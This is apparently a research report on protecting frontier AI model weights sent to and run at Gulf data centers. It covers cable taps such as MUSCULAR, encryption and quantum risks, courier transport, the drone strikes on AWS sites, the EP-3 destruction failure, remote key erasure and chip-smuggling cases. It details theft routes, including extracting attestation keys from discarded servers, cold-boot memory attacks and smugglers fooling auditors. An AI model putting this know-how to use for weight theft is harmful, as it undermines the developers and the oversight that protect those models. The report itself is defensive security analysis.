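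A developer has only one chance to secure a data center, which is during construction. The Gladstone report warns that dozens of data centers may prove impossible to secure once they are built. At the Gulf sites that have not yet been built, developers can still decide who finishes the halls and who monitors the work. For the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, much of that work is probably already done, and no public account shows whether anyone from OpenAI monitored it.

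## Can model checkpoints be intercepted between countries?

Even if a foreign site is well built, the developer still has to send the weights there. A checkpoint sent from Virginia to Abu Dhabi typically crosses the Atlantic to Britain, France or Spain, goes overland to Marseille, and continues by sea to Egypt, down the Red Sea and around Arabia. Different people can tap the line at each stage.

| Stretch | Who can tap it most easily | Under what authority |
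|---|---|---|
| Training site, American fiber and landing station | US agencies, through the carrier | A warrant or surveillance law; none for a foreign service |
| Open ocean | A few navies with specialized submarines | Mostly the intelligence agency's own national rules |
| Transit countries | Their intelligence services, through local operators | National law, such as Britain's bulk interception warrants |
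| Emirati landing station and fiber to the site | Emirati agencies, through the national operators | Emirati law, little of it public |

(The table is an inference from who controls each stretch. No public case involves a checkpoint.)

Tapping a cable at sea is possible but hard. In the 1970s, US Navy divers put recorders on a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk and came back for the tapes. A modern fiber cable carries far more data than a recorder on the seabed could hold, so a spy would need a way to bring the data ashore. Tapping is easier on land, where the cable's operator can give a spy agency a copy of the traffic. In June 2013 the Guardian reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was tapping fiber cables where they came ashore in Britain and keeping the contents for three days.

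### The NSA's taps on Google and Yahoo

The closest precedent for stealing a checkpoint in transit is MUSCULAR, a joint program of GCHQ and the NSA. The Washington Post disclosed it in an October 2013 report, which The Tico Times reprinted as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). The evidence comes from documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden and interviews with officials. The White House declined to confirm or deny it.

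Google and Yahoo guarded their data centers closely and connected them with fiber they had bought or leased for their own use, but they did not encrypt all the traffic on those links. From undisclosed points outside the United States, the two agencies copied entire data flows into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA tools then unpacked the companies' internal data formats, and filters discarded what the agency did not want, such as traffic from Google's web crawler. In one 30-day period, the agencies sent about 181 million new records to NSA headquarters.

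Yahoo's network sometimes moved entire email archives from one data center to another, which is much like moving a model checkpoint. An unencrypted checkpoint sent over the same links would have gone into the same buffer as the archives.

The foreign location also gave the NSA more legal freedom. It already had court-approved access to Google and Yahoo accounts at home. Abroad, it could work under Executive Order 12333, which sets the basic powers of US intelligence agencies, and presume that anyone using a foreign link was a foreigner. IEEE Spectrum's *NSA Intercepts Links to Google, Yahoo Data Centers* describes such collection as beyond most US statutory limits. The court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance at home has no jurisdiction abroad. In 2011, one of its judges ruled that a much smaller program using similar methods on cables in the United States was illegal.

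### What encryption leaves for an interceptor

Google was already working quickly to encrypt the links between its data centers when the story broke. Its security chief, Eric Grosse, who later contributed to the SL5 draft standard, had called the effort "an arms race" the month before. Yahoo had announced no such plans, but said in April 2014 that it had encrypted all traffic between its data centers. Microsoft and Amazon also say they encrypt traffic between theirs. These are the companies' own statements, and no public account has turned up that describes how any developer protects a checkpoint on its way to the Gulf.

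If the encryption works, an interceptor gets ciphertext, which looks like random bits. With a 256-bit key, a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need around 10⁵¹ years to find the right one.

The interceptor still sees how much data passes and when. Two terabytes sent to every foreign site in one night, a week before a product launch, would reveal roughly how large the new model is. A host service would also learn when to look for readable weights on the machines. A developer can hide this by filling the line with meaningless data at all times, which uses extra bandwidth but is otherwise easy.

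### Does it pay to record now and decrypt later?

A spy can store the ciphertext and try to decrypt it with a future quantum computer, but such a computer would not help much against the cipher itself. The best known quantum method reduces the search for a 256-bit key to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would still take around 10²² years at a billion steps a second.

The weaker point is how the two ends agree on the encryption key. They usually do this with public-key cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. An interceptor who had recorded both the key exchange and the ciphertext could then decrypt the checkpoint. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a machine with under a million error-prone qubits could break RSA-2048, a common public-key scheme, in less than a week. No publicly known machine has close to that many qubits, and nobody can confidently predict when one will.

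Developers can already fix this by using a key-exchange method that NIST published in August 2024, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They could also carry the keys to the site by hand and skip the public-key step.

An interceptor also has to know what to record. A fiber channel running at 400 gigabits per second carries about 4.3 petabytes a day, over two thousand times the size of the two-terabyte model. The filters in MUSCULAR worked because the agencies could read the traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, an interceptor can filter only by size, timing and destination, though those may be enough to identify a checkpoint, which would then fit on a single hard drive.

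Weights lose value quickly, which makes it unattractive to record encrypted weights and wait years to decrypt them. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Sixteen months later, Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which was comparable by Meta's own tests. Someone who had recorded GPT-4's weights in transit and needed 16 months to decrypt them would have gained little over downloading Llama for free. If a model's value halves every year (an assumed rate, but not an unreasonable one), about 3% is left after five years and 0.1% after ten.

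This argument fails if open models stop catching up, for instance because governments restrict them. A large intelligence service may well record the traffic anyway, since recording is cheap and other data on the cable, such as customers' conversations, may stay sensitive for decades. But a service that wants a competitive model needs it within months, so it has good reason to look for another way past the encryption.

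### Going around the cipher

Intelligence services have repeatedly read encrypted traffic without breaking a sound cipher. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades they sold rigged machines to governments around the world. In December 2015 the American company Juniper Networks disclosed that someone had planted code in its firewall software that let an attacker decrypt traffic between sites. Some versions had contained the code since 2012.

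Encryptors also have to decrypt the data at the receiving end of a link. An NSA sketch of Google's network marked a point where this happened with a note that encryption was "added and removed here!" On a link to Abu Dhabi, one such point is in the UAE, so the Emirati intelligence service has little reason to tap the submarine cable. Better targets would be the encryptor at the site, the keys inside it, or the cable on the encryptor's unencrypted side.

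Encrypting the checkpoint itself before it leaves the training site largely closes this gap. The encryptor at the far end then removes only the outer layer of encryption, leaving the file encrypted. The developer later releases the file's key to machines that pass attestation, so the security of the weights again depends on protecting those machines.

Sending weights back from the foreign site is riskier for the developer than sending them out. If the site trains or adjusts the model, the weights are readable on a machine in the host state until that machine encrypts them for transfer. Someone who controls the machine can copy the weights before then, or alter the model and send back a sabotaged version. A digital signature would detect changes made in transit, but not changes made before the machine signed the file.

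### American rules on submarine cables

A cable's *submarine line terminal equipment* converts light from the cable into electrical signals for networks on land. The FCC's *Accelerating Submarine Cable Deployment* (2026), the draft of its June order, notes that this equipment can now be in a data center far inland, and that its owner can view, control or stop traffic. A company can rent unused fiber in someone else's cable and attach its own equipment.

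The FCC has tried to keep rival states out of that position. In August 2025, its first order, *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025), barred cable licensees from new capacity deals that would let a company controlled by a foreign adversary install or run terminal equipment on a cable landing in the United States. On 25 June 2026, the FCC (2026) also required owners and operators of terminal equipment on these cables to hold a license.

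Most of them get the license automatically, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026), but companies controlled by foreign adversaries do not get it for new equipment. Licensees may no longer use such companies as service providers or add major components made by them. The FCC made an exception for urgent repairs at sea, because few ships can do the work. Some of the rules took effect on 25 September, but the FCC (2026) delayed many others indefinitely.

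Anthropic supported licensing the equipment. The International Connectivity Coalition, an industry group, told the FCC that Anthropic's filing contained technical errors about cable security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026).

The rules cover only the first cable that a checkpoint travels through on its way to the Gulf. They don't govern the landing stations in Marseille, Egypt or the UAE, and the UAE is not on the US list of foreign adversaries. The rules should make it harder for China to cut off or monitor traffic at the American end, but they help prevent theft mainly if a developer's encryption fails.

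### The SL5 draft standard's answer

Thiergart and colleagues propose putting at least two encryptors from different manufacturers in series on every link between secure facilities. A flaw like Juniper's in one encryptor would then expose only another layer of ciphertext. The idea comes from the NSA, which uses layered commercial encryption for classified data. Its *Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package V1.1* (2018) describes sending such data across untrusted networks inside multiple encrypted tunnels.

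The draft requires each encryptor to meet level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which includes protection against physical tampering. According to the draft, NSA-certified "Type 1" encryptors might be preferable if the government cooperates, but it remains an open question whether commercial ones are good enough. The draft also requires all traffic from a weight enclave to leave the secure area through a protected conduit, even when it is encrypted. Ordinary US rules for rooms that handle secret information require this only for unencrypted traffic. A conduit can protect traffic between two nearby buildings, but building one to a data center in Abu Dhabi is not feasible.

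Two encryptors give much less protection if the host country's intelligence service gets into the room, because the data is unencrypted just past the second one. The draft also lists as an open question whether long-distance connections can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryptors in series.

The draft mostly keeps weights from being sent between countries over a network. It forbids direct network links between enclaves at different facilities and limits each enclave's outgoing bandwidth so that a thief can't send out two terabytes. The limit also applies to the developer, so any transfer above it has to travel on encrypted physical media.

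### Training one model in two countries

That rule would be a nuisance for delivering a finished model, but it could make it impossible to train one model in two countries. In the usual method, each site works on different data and the sites then combine their changes to the weights, so that both continue with the same model. If the changes take up as much space as the two-terabyte model, and each training step takes ten seconds (an assumed figure), the sites need these average speeds in each direction:

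| How often the sites exchange changes | Speed needed |
|---|---|
| Every step | 1.6 terabits per second |
| Every 500 steps, or 83 minutes | 3.2 gigabits per second |
| Once a day | 185 megabits per second |

DiLoCo, a training method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, works with an exchange every 500 steps. It matched ordinary training in experiments on models of up to 400 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the one in the table. Daily exchanges would be more than 8,000 steps apart. Compression can reduce the data exchanged, perhaps several times over.

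Even the daily exchange needs 185 times the capacity that a one-megabit limit allows. Raising the limit enough to allow the exchange would also let a thief take the whole model in a day. The changes to the weights need protection too, because someone with the starting checkpoint and every later change could reconstruct the finished weights.

Couriers could carry the changes instead. If each site trains for a day and then waits 24 hours for the courier, its chips are idle half the time. The sites could keep training with day-old changes, but the resulting model would be somewhat worse. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchange by physical media as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. They concede that their rule may prevent geographically distributed training altogether. A developer that wants to follow the draft should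 probably plan to do each training run in one country.

### Carrying weights on drives

For a finished model, a courier is a good alternative to a cable. Sending two terabytes at ten gigabits per second takes 27 minutes, while flying them to Abu Dhabi might take two days. If the site will use the model for four months, the delay is less than 2% of that time.

AI companies already carry data between countries on hard drives. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 4.8 petabytes of training data on drives in their suitcases, to train a model on Nvidia chips there. They split up the drives to avoid attracting customs' attention.

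Officials can seize the drives a courier carries. In August 2013, British police held David Miranda, the partner of a journalist working on the Snowden documents, for nearly nine hours while he changed planes at Heathrow, and seized his encrypted files. A British official later told a court that the authorities still couldn't read much of the material, but that Miranda had carried a password on paper for one of the files. A courier carrying weights should fly direct and have no access to the decryption key, which the developer can send once the drive has arrived.

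Customs officers who copy a properly encrypted drive gain no more than someone tapping a cable, but they could also tamper with the drive. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky described a hacking group that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from a dozen manufacturers. A site should therefore read an incoming drive on an isolated machine, check the developer's signature on the file, and never connect the drive itself to the enclave.

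In principle, sending the drive in a diplomatic bag would keep customs from inspecting it. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a host state may not open or detain a diplomatic bag, but the bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use. A company's commercial model doesn't obviously qualify, so the US government would have to make the shipment official business. Saudi Arabia also joined the convention with a reservation. If its officials suspect that a bag contains something improper, they can ask the embassy to open it in front of them, and send it back if the embassy refuses.

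## What happens to the weights if a foreign site is attacked, abandoned or seized?

In a war or a revolution, a developer can lose a whole building and every copy of the weights inside it, rather than the single drive a customs officer can seize. War has already disabled commercial data centers in the Gulf.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE. Another drone landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Analysts cited by DefenseScoop said this was probably the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a large American cloud company's data center.

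Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, each with one or more data centers. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to keep running. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026) reports that the strikes badly impaired two of the three Emirati zones and disrupted or degraded at least 59 services across both countries. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting caused more damage.

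Amazon first expected to restore connections within several hours, then revised this to "at least a day" as the damage spread. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which made the whole Bahrain region unavailable. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody could independently verify the claim. However, Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) treats a July strike as fact.

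In September Amazon announced that it could not restore data left in Bahrain or data stored only in one of the Emirati zones, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Most Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere before the region failed.

These strikes destroyed equipment and interrupted services. There are no reports of data theft from the damaged sites, and it is not publicly known whether any of them held a frontier model's weights. According to EnterpriseAM, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it struck the Bahrain site because the site provided intelligence to the US military, a motive unrelated to theft.

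### How a strike could help a thief

No known theft of weights has followed an attack on a data center, so this paragraph is inference. A strike could help a thief if guards leave, emergency crews come in, damaged equipment is taken off site, or staff rush to move data.

Guards should leave a building that is under fire. Even a US Navy research center, the Naval Command, Control, and Ocean Surveillance Center, told employees in imminent danger to get out immediately and leave classified material behind. Someone would then arrange to watch the perimeter if conditions allowed. A commercial site can hardly ask its staff to do more, so two-person rules and escorts may lapse for a few hours.

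The people who do enter a data center during an emergency work for the host state. In the UAE, the fire department cut the power to one Amazon site and its generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Local officials therefore controlled the site's power during the emergency. Nothing suggests that the crews did anything but fight the fire, though an intelligence officer could enter a site with such a crew.

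The power cut would have protected any weights in the servers' memory, because ordinary memory loses its contents without power. The danger comes later, when hundreds of machines restart and request their keys at once. A developer eager to restore service may be tempted to approve every request. It would be safer to treat each machine as new hardware and withhold its keys until the developer's own staff have inspected it.

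Damaged equipment leaves the site through repair firms, insurers and scrap dealers, and the data on ruined drives may still be recoverable. A recovery company got about 99% of the data off a drive that fell to earth with the space shuttle Columbia, so Amazon's failure to restore its customers' data doesn't prove that an intelligence laboratory would fail too. We found no public account of what happened to Amazon's damaged drives. If a developer encrypted the weights and never stored the key on the same machine, damaged drives are of little use to anyone who obtains them.

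Moving weights in a hurry is the most avoidable risk. Amazon advised customers to restore their systems from remote backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. A developer that did the same with a model might put the weights in a rented data hall with weaker protection, or lift the limit on outgoing data to get them out in time. Neither is necessary for a finished model, because the developer has the original at home and can delete the foreign copy.

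A site that trains models may hold the only copy of its latest checkpoint. If couriers take an encrypted checkpoint out every day, the developer loses at most a day's work, or about 1% of a 90-day training run. That seems a small loss in exchange for never having to rush terabytes out of a war zone.

### Seizure by the host or its successor

A government that seizes a site openly gets the machines, the building and perhaps some of the staff, and it no longer has to hurry or hide. But the developer would know immediately, and the government would probably lose its supply of American chips. A Gulf government that wanted the weights would probably do better to copy them in secret and keep the partnership.

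This restraint depends on who is in power. A new government might care little about American chips, or might already have lost access to them. The Emirati and Saudi monarchies show no sign of being about to fall, but people said much the same of the Shah of Iran in 1977. Two years later, Iran's revolutionary government inherited 79 F-14 fighters that the United States had sold to the Shah when he was a trusted ally, and it still flew some of them decades later.

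A seizure exposes only the models on site that day, which limits the developer's loss. A data center may operate for 15 years, while a frontier model loses most of its value within a few years. The developer may also get some warning. The Iranian revolution followed a year of unrest, although Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990.

Brookings points out that no treaty or other agreement with a host state can guarantee the machines' physical safety. It also expects hosts to gain leverage over American decisions as more of the industry depends on their sites. A host could use that leverage without seizing anything, for instance by threatening to keep the equipment if a developer tried to leave.

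### The EP-3 on Hainan

If guards and treaties fail, the remaining defense is to destroy the secrets before anyone can take them. The best-documented attempt took place aboard a US Navy EP-3, a plane that collected radio and radar signals. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with it about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The EP-3's pilot, Shane Osborn, regained control and landed at a Chinese military airfield.

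Investigators from the U.S. Navy and NSA interviewed all 24 crew members and re-enacted how they had destroyed material. The Intercept published the investigators' report with *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The crew had about 40 minutes between the collision and the landing, which the investigators thought was enough to throw everything sensitive out of the plane. But the crew spent the first part of that time preparing to bail out, and one member told The Intercept that only about 20 minutes remained when they began destroying material.

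The crew had no shredder, so they tore up paper by hand. Their only proper tool was a dull hatchet about 16 inches long. They smashed the screens and controls, which were easy to reach, but left the tuners and signal processors, which mattered far more. Someone used a metal box of cryptographic keys as a hammer until it burst open, and the crew lost time gathering up the contents.

The noise made it hard to pass on orders, and many of the crew still expected to come down in the sea. One of them, the officer responsible for the intercepted communications, decided not to throw that material out, and it stayed in a cabinet. An undamaged laptop stayed in the galley. Nobody told the pilot, who left the plane believing that the job was done.

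Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill, and eight had no training in it. The crew had also brought much more material than the mission required, including nearly a month's worth of keys, and had no complete inventory of it. The investigators could therefore never be sure what China had gained.

The captured keys did the least harm. The designers of American encryption equipment had assumed that an enemy would capture some of it, so they made it useless without the current key. The military replaced every exposed key within 15 hours, except a worldwide GPS key that had 250,000 users and took nearly two weeks to replace. The intelligence material could be protected only by destroying it in time. The investigators rated the damage to encryption as low and the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium.

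Legal arguments did not protect the aircraft either. The United States and China disagreed over whether China had a right to inspect it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). China removed the classified equipment anyway and returned the plane in pieces.

Weights in a data center are more like the EP-3's intelligence material than its keys, because a copied model keeps working whatever the developer changes afterwards. Destroying the hardware by hand would also be too slow. If a site had 12,500 servers and each took two minutes to wreck, 20 people would need about 21 hours.

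### Revoking keys and erasing weights

A developer can protect weights roughly as the Navy's designers protected encryption equipment, by making captured machines useless without a key. The Navy protected future radio messages by switching to new keys, but a model file encrypted under an old key stays readable to anyone who has both the file and that key. The developer therefore has to stop releasing the key and destroy every copy of it at the site.

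| Measure | What it removes | How fast it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to release keys | A machine's ability to unlock the weights after a restart | At once, even if the site is cut off | The machine already has the key, or someone has copied it |
| Erase the keys on site | The ability to read the encrypted files there | Under a second once the command arrives | The command never arrives, or weights remain in memory |
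| Cut the power | Readable weights and keys in memory | Usually seconds to minutes | The seizer controls the power |
| Overwrite the drives | The encrypted files themselves | About 17 minutes for 2 TB at 2 gigabytes per second | Someone interrupts it, or a drive is damaged |

(The table is an inference from how such systems work. No public test has tried these measures at a site with frontier weights.)

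Erasing the encryption keys works best combined with clearing the accelerators' memory or cutting their power, because the weights in that memory stay readable until one of those happens. Cutting the power means shutting off batteries and generators too. The data then takes a moment to fade, and in 2008 researchers at Princeton showed that chilling ordinary memory chips could preserve their contents for minutes or longer. Accelerator memory runs hot and sits inside the chip's package, which should make this attack harder.

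Companies have remotely locked computers in foreign offices during government raids. In May 2015, when Quebec tax investigators arrived at Uber's Montreal office, staff at its San Francisco headquarters logged off the office's computers, Bloomberg reported in 2018. This shows that a quick command from abroad can work when the connection is up and the investigators don't expect it. A judge later wrote that the logoff looked like an attempt to obstruct justice. Employees in Abu Dhabi could go to prison for something similar, which is a good reason not to rely on them to erase the weights.

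A prepared attacker seizing a data center would cut its data links first and keep the power on. FBI agents also relied on keeping a machine running in 2013, when they grabbed the open laptop of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, before he could lock it. With the data center's links cut, an erase command would never arrive, and withholding keys would not affect machines that already had them. The attacker would still have to get the weights out of protected memory, but could keep trying for as long as the power and cooling lasted.

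The isolation in the SL5 draft standard makes this problem somewhat worse, because a weight enclave with few outside connections also has few routes for an emergency command. The obvious answer is a timer that makes each machine erase its keys and clear its memory unless the developer renews its permission every hour, say. Cutting the cable would then lead to erasure instead of preventing it.

A timer in ordinary software would not be enough. The operator of a server can pause a confidential virtual machine, which stops the program that checks the time while the memory keeps its contents. The timer therefore has to be in the accelerator or another tamper-resistant part with its own clock, and it must be able to clear the memory without help from the server. Current accelerators lack the hardware protection this requires.

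False alarms would be easy to recover from, at least technically. Damaged cables in the Red Sea slowed internet traffic in the UAE and elsewhere in September 2025, and a longer break could trigger the timers. But the encrypted files would still be on the drives, so once the connection returned, the developer would only have to check the machines and send the keys again. A server could then reload its 250 gigabytes in under a minute at five gigabytes per second.

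The EP-3 crew had to decide what to destroy while they were still in shock. A developer can prepare in advance by keeping an exact list of which machines hold which weights, choosing which events trigger erasure, and practicing the erasure on live systems. It can also erase the weights early, since it loses only some hours of service if the crisis passes.

Those hours may matter a great deal to the host. If Emirati ministries come to rely on models running in Abu Dhabi, as Oracle's chairman hopes, a developer that erased the weights at the first sign of trouble would shut down part of the government's work during a war. The government might well demand a guarantee beforehand that the developer will never do this.

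## How is chip diversion connected to weight theft?

American officials have so far worried more about the chips at foreign sites than about the weights. Chip diversion means moving export-controlled AI chips, or access to them, to a user or country not authorized to have them. Prosecutors have brought many diversion cases, and several defendants have pleaded guilty.

Chip diversion is connected to weight theft because a thief needs chips to run stolen weights, discarded equipment can carry data or keys, and poor control of a building can allow both crimes. However, a diverted chip doesn't normally carry a usable model, because an accelerator's memory loses its contents soon after it is unplugged. Most of the smugglers described below also appear to have shipped new servers that had never run a model. A thief can also copy weights without moving any chips.

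### The hardware a thief needs

To run a stolen model, a thief needs enough accelerator memory to hold it. Accelerators commonly come eight to a server, so the two-terabyte model needs at least this much:

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Servers for one copy | Memory left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 gigabytes | 4 (32 chips) | 560 gigabytes |
| H200 | 141 gigabytes | 2 (16 chips) | 256 gigabytes |
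| B300 | 288 gigabytes | 1 (8 chips) | 304 gigabytes |

(The rest is arithmetic from the memory sizes. The leftover memory holds users' conversations while the model works on them, so a thief with many users would want more.)

An indictment described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) cites an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, the four servers needed to run one copy of the model would cost about $1.1 million, and the whole order could run six copies. Almost any state could afford the hardware for one copy, as could a rich criminal group.

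Serving the model widely takes far more chips. If ten million people use it every day and each receives 5,000 tokens of output, the thief must generate 50 billion tokens a day, or about 580,000 a second. If each 32-chip copy produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its users, meeting average demand takes about 58 copies. Tripling that for busy hours brings the total to about 5,600 H100s, which would cost just under $200 million at the price above. The 10,000-token rate is an assumption, and the real one could easily be several times higher or lower.

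China almost certainly has enough chips for either purpose. American prosecutors allege that a single group diverted $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks of 2025, more than twice what the wide service would need. China also buys weaker Nvidia chips legally, and those sales came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Most of these chips presumably belong to companies with their own uses for them, but the Chinese government could easily find 32 for a stolen model.

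Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are hard to keep running. Its spokesman said the company doesn't support or repair restricted products (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). The lack of support and repairs should hurt a large service, but at the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, 32 chips would have about one hardware fault every three months, which a few spare parts would cover.

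Chip controls therefore limit how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but they don't make theft pointless, and they may make it more attractive to a state that can't get enough chips to train its own frontier model. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train a model that is now old, while 32 are enough to run a stolen one.

### The smuggling cases

The best public evidence of chip diversion comes from American prosecutors. The largest case, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, concerns a server maker widely believed to be Super Micro. The department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes another, from an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper.

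| Defendants | Route | Quantity | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw, Chang and Sun (Super Micro case) | United States to Taiwan, then to a company in Southeast Asia, then to China in unmarked boxes | $2.5 billion of servers bought in 2024 and 2025, at least $510 million of them diverted in a few weeks | Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang was a fugitive when charged |
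| Hsu and his company Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper) | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere under false shipping papers | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer | Los Angeles area to Malaysia and Singapore, then to China | More than $300 million of servers | Arrested in October 2026, case pending |

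These are allegations, except for what Hsu, his company and Sun have admitted. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported Sun's plea, and NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reported Liaw's.

Asian governments have started prosecuting too. Singapore has charged an executive and two companies over the purchase of 917 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 to China.

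*Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a California court sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips. That is two days longer than Linwei Ding's sentence for stealing Google's trade secrets.

None of the three American cases in the table ran through the Gulf. For that region, American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* mentions reports from 2022 that G42 was transferring advanced American chips to China, after which Washington pressed the company to divest from Chinese businesses. The paper doesn't cite a court case, so these reports are much weaker evidence than a guilty plea.

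### What leaves in a broken server

Accelerators lose their data when the power is off, but the equipment around them often keeps it. A server's drives may hold a copy of the weights so that it can restart quickly. Its management controller stores passwords and network settings, and some network cards have their own storage. A site of 100,000 accelerators would have about 37 faults a day, as estimated earlier. If each fault led to one replaced part, about 13,500 parts a year would go to repair firms, suppliers or scrap dealers.

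Morgan Stanley lost control of customer data this way after it hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. The movers resold some of them, and devices with unencrypted customer data turned up on an internet auction site. The US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the bank's brokerage arm $35 million in 2022. Resold hardware can also expose cryptographic keys. The security company ESET examined 16 used corporate routers in 2023 and found that nine still contained sensitive data, including passwords and keys.

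A server can also be useful to a thief for its identity. If a server leaves the site but stays on the developer's list of approved machines, a thief could take as long as necessary to extract its attestation key in a laboratory, as in TEE.fail, and then use that key to ask the developer for the weights. (This is an inference.)

Standard disposal practice deals with most of this. NIST's guidelines distinguish between *clearing* a drive, which defeats ordinary recovery software, *purging* it, which should defeat a laboratory, and destroying it. Deleting the only key to an encrypted drive can count as purging, provided that the drive never held unencrypted data. For solid-state drives with classified data, the NSA requires grinding them into particles about two millimetres across. A foreign site with frontier weights could reasonably adopt these rules:

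- Encrypt every drive before its first use and keep the key off the machine.
- Grind up discarded drives on site, with two people watching and checking serial numbers against the inventory.
- Reset or destroy controllers, network cards and switches, since a drive-only policy misses them.
- Pay suppliers for the right to keep failed parts, because ordinary warranties often require their return.
- Take a server off the approved list, and revoke its credentials, before anyone unplugs it.

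These rules cost little compared with the accelerators. Like the site's other procedures, they depend on the people who carry them out, and the host may have bribed or threatened those people.

### Missing chips as a warning about weights

An installed server that disappears from a working data center is strong evidence that the site can't protect model weights. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and if someone can get one past the guards unnoticed, someone else can surely carry out a pocket-sized drive.

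The Super Micro case is different because the servers allegedly went from the buyer to a shipping company and on to China. We can therefore learn little from it about the locks and guards at working data centers, but more about inspections. According to the indictment, the defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers in warehouses to fool the manufacturer's auditors. They allegedly later used a hair dryer to help move serial number stickers, then reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector who counts boxes and reads labels would be no better at spotting a server that someone had opened and modified.

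Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, said in December 2025 that the Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites, and that there was no evidence of illicit transfers (The Business Times, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*). The Malaysian ministry has said that its routine visits should not be "taken to mean that a company has been cleared" (CNA, *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*). In November 2026 the United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist over alleged chip diversion to China (Hindustan Times, *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on the allegation.

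A clean record on chip diversion is much weaker evidence about the risk of weight theft than a bad one. Copying weights doesn't remove any hardware, so a host country's intelligence service could do it at a site where every chip is accounted for. A Gulf government might guard its chips carefully because it wants more of them, while its intelligence service copies the model weights running on them.

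### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to replace inspectors' reports with a measurement. In the strictest version, a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and sends it back. Light in a fiber covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away. If the trusted computer is in Abu Dhabi, a reply that fast shows that the chip isn't in China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key. One chip also can't reply in place of missing ones, because each has its own key.

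Nvidia's current tool, Fleet Intelligence, is less strict. Customers install software that sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. On Nvidia's two newest chip generations, the tool also checks the hardware cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explained that it estimates location partly from network delays. When the tool came out in 2025, it was voluntary and could not switch a chip off, so Jacobs doubted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it would do much against smuggling.

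On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could power about that many.

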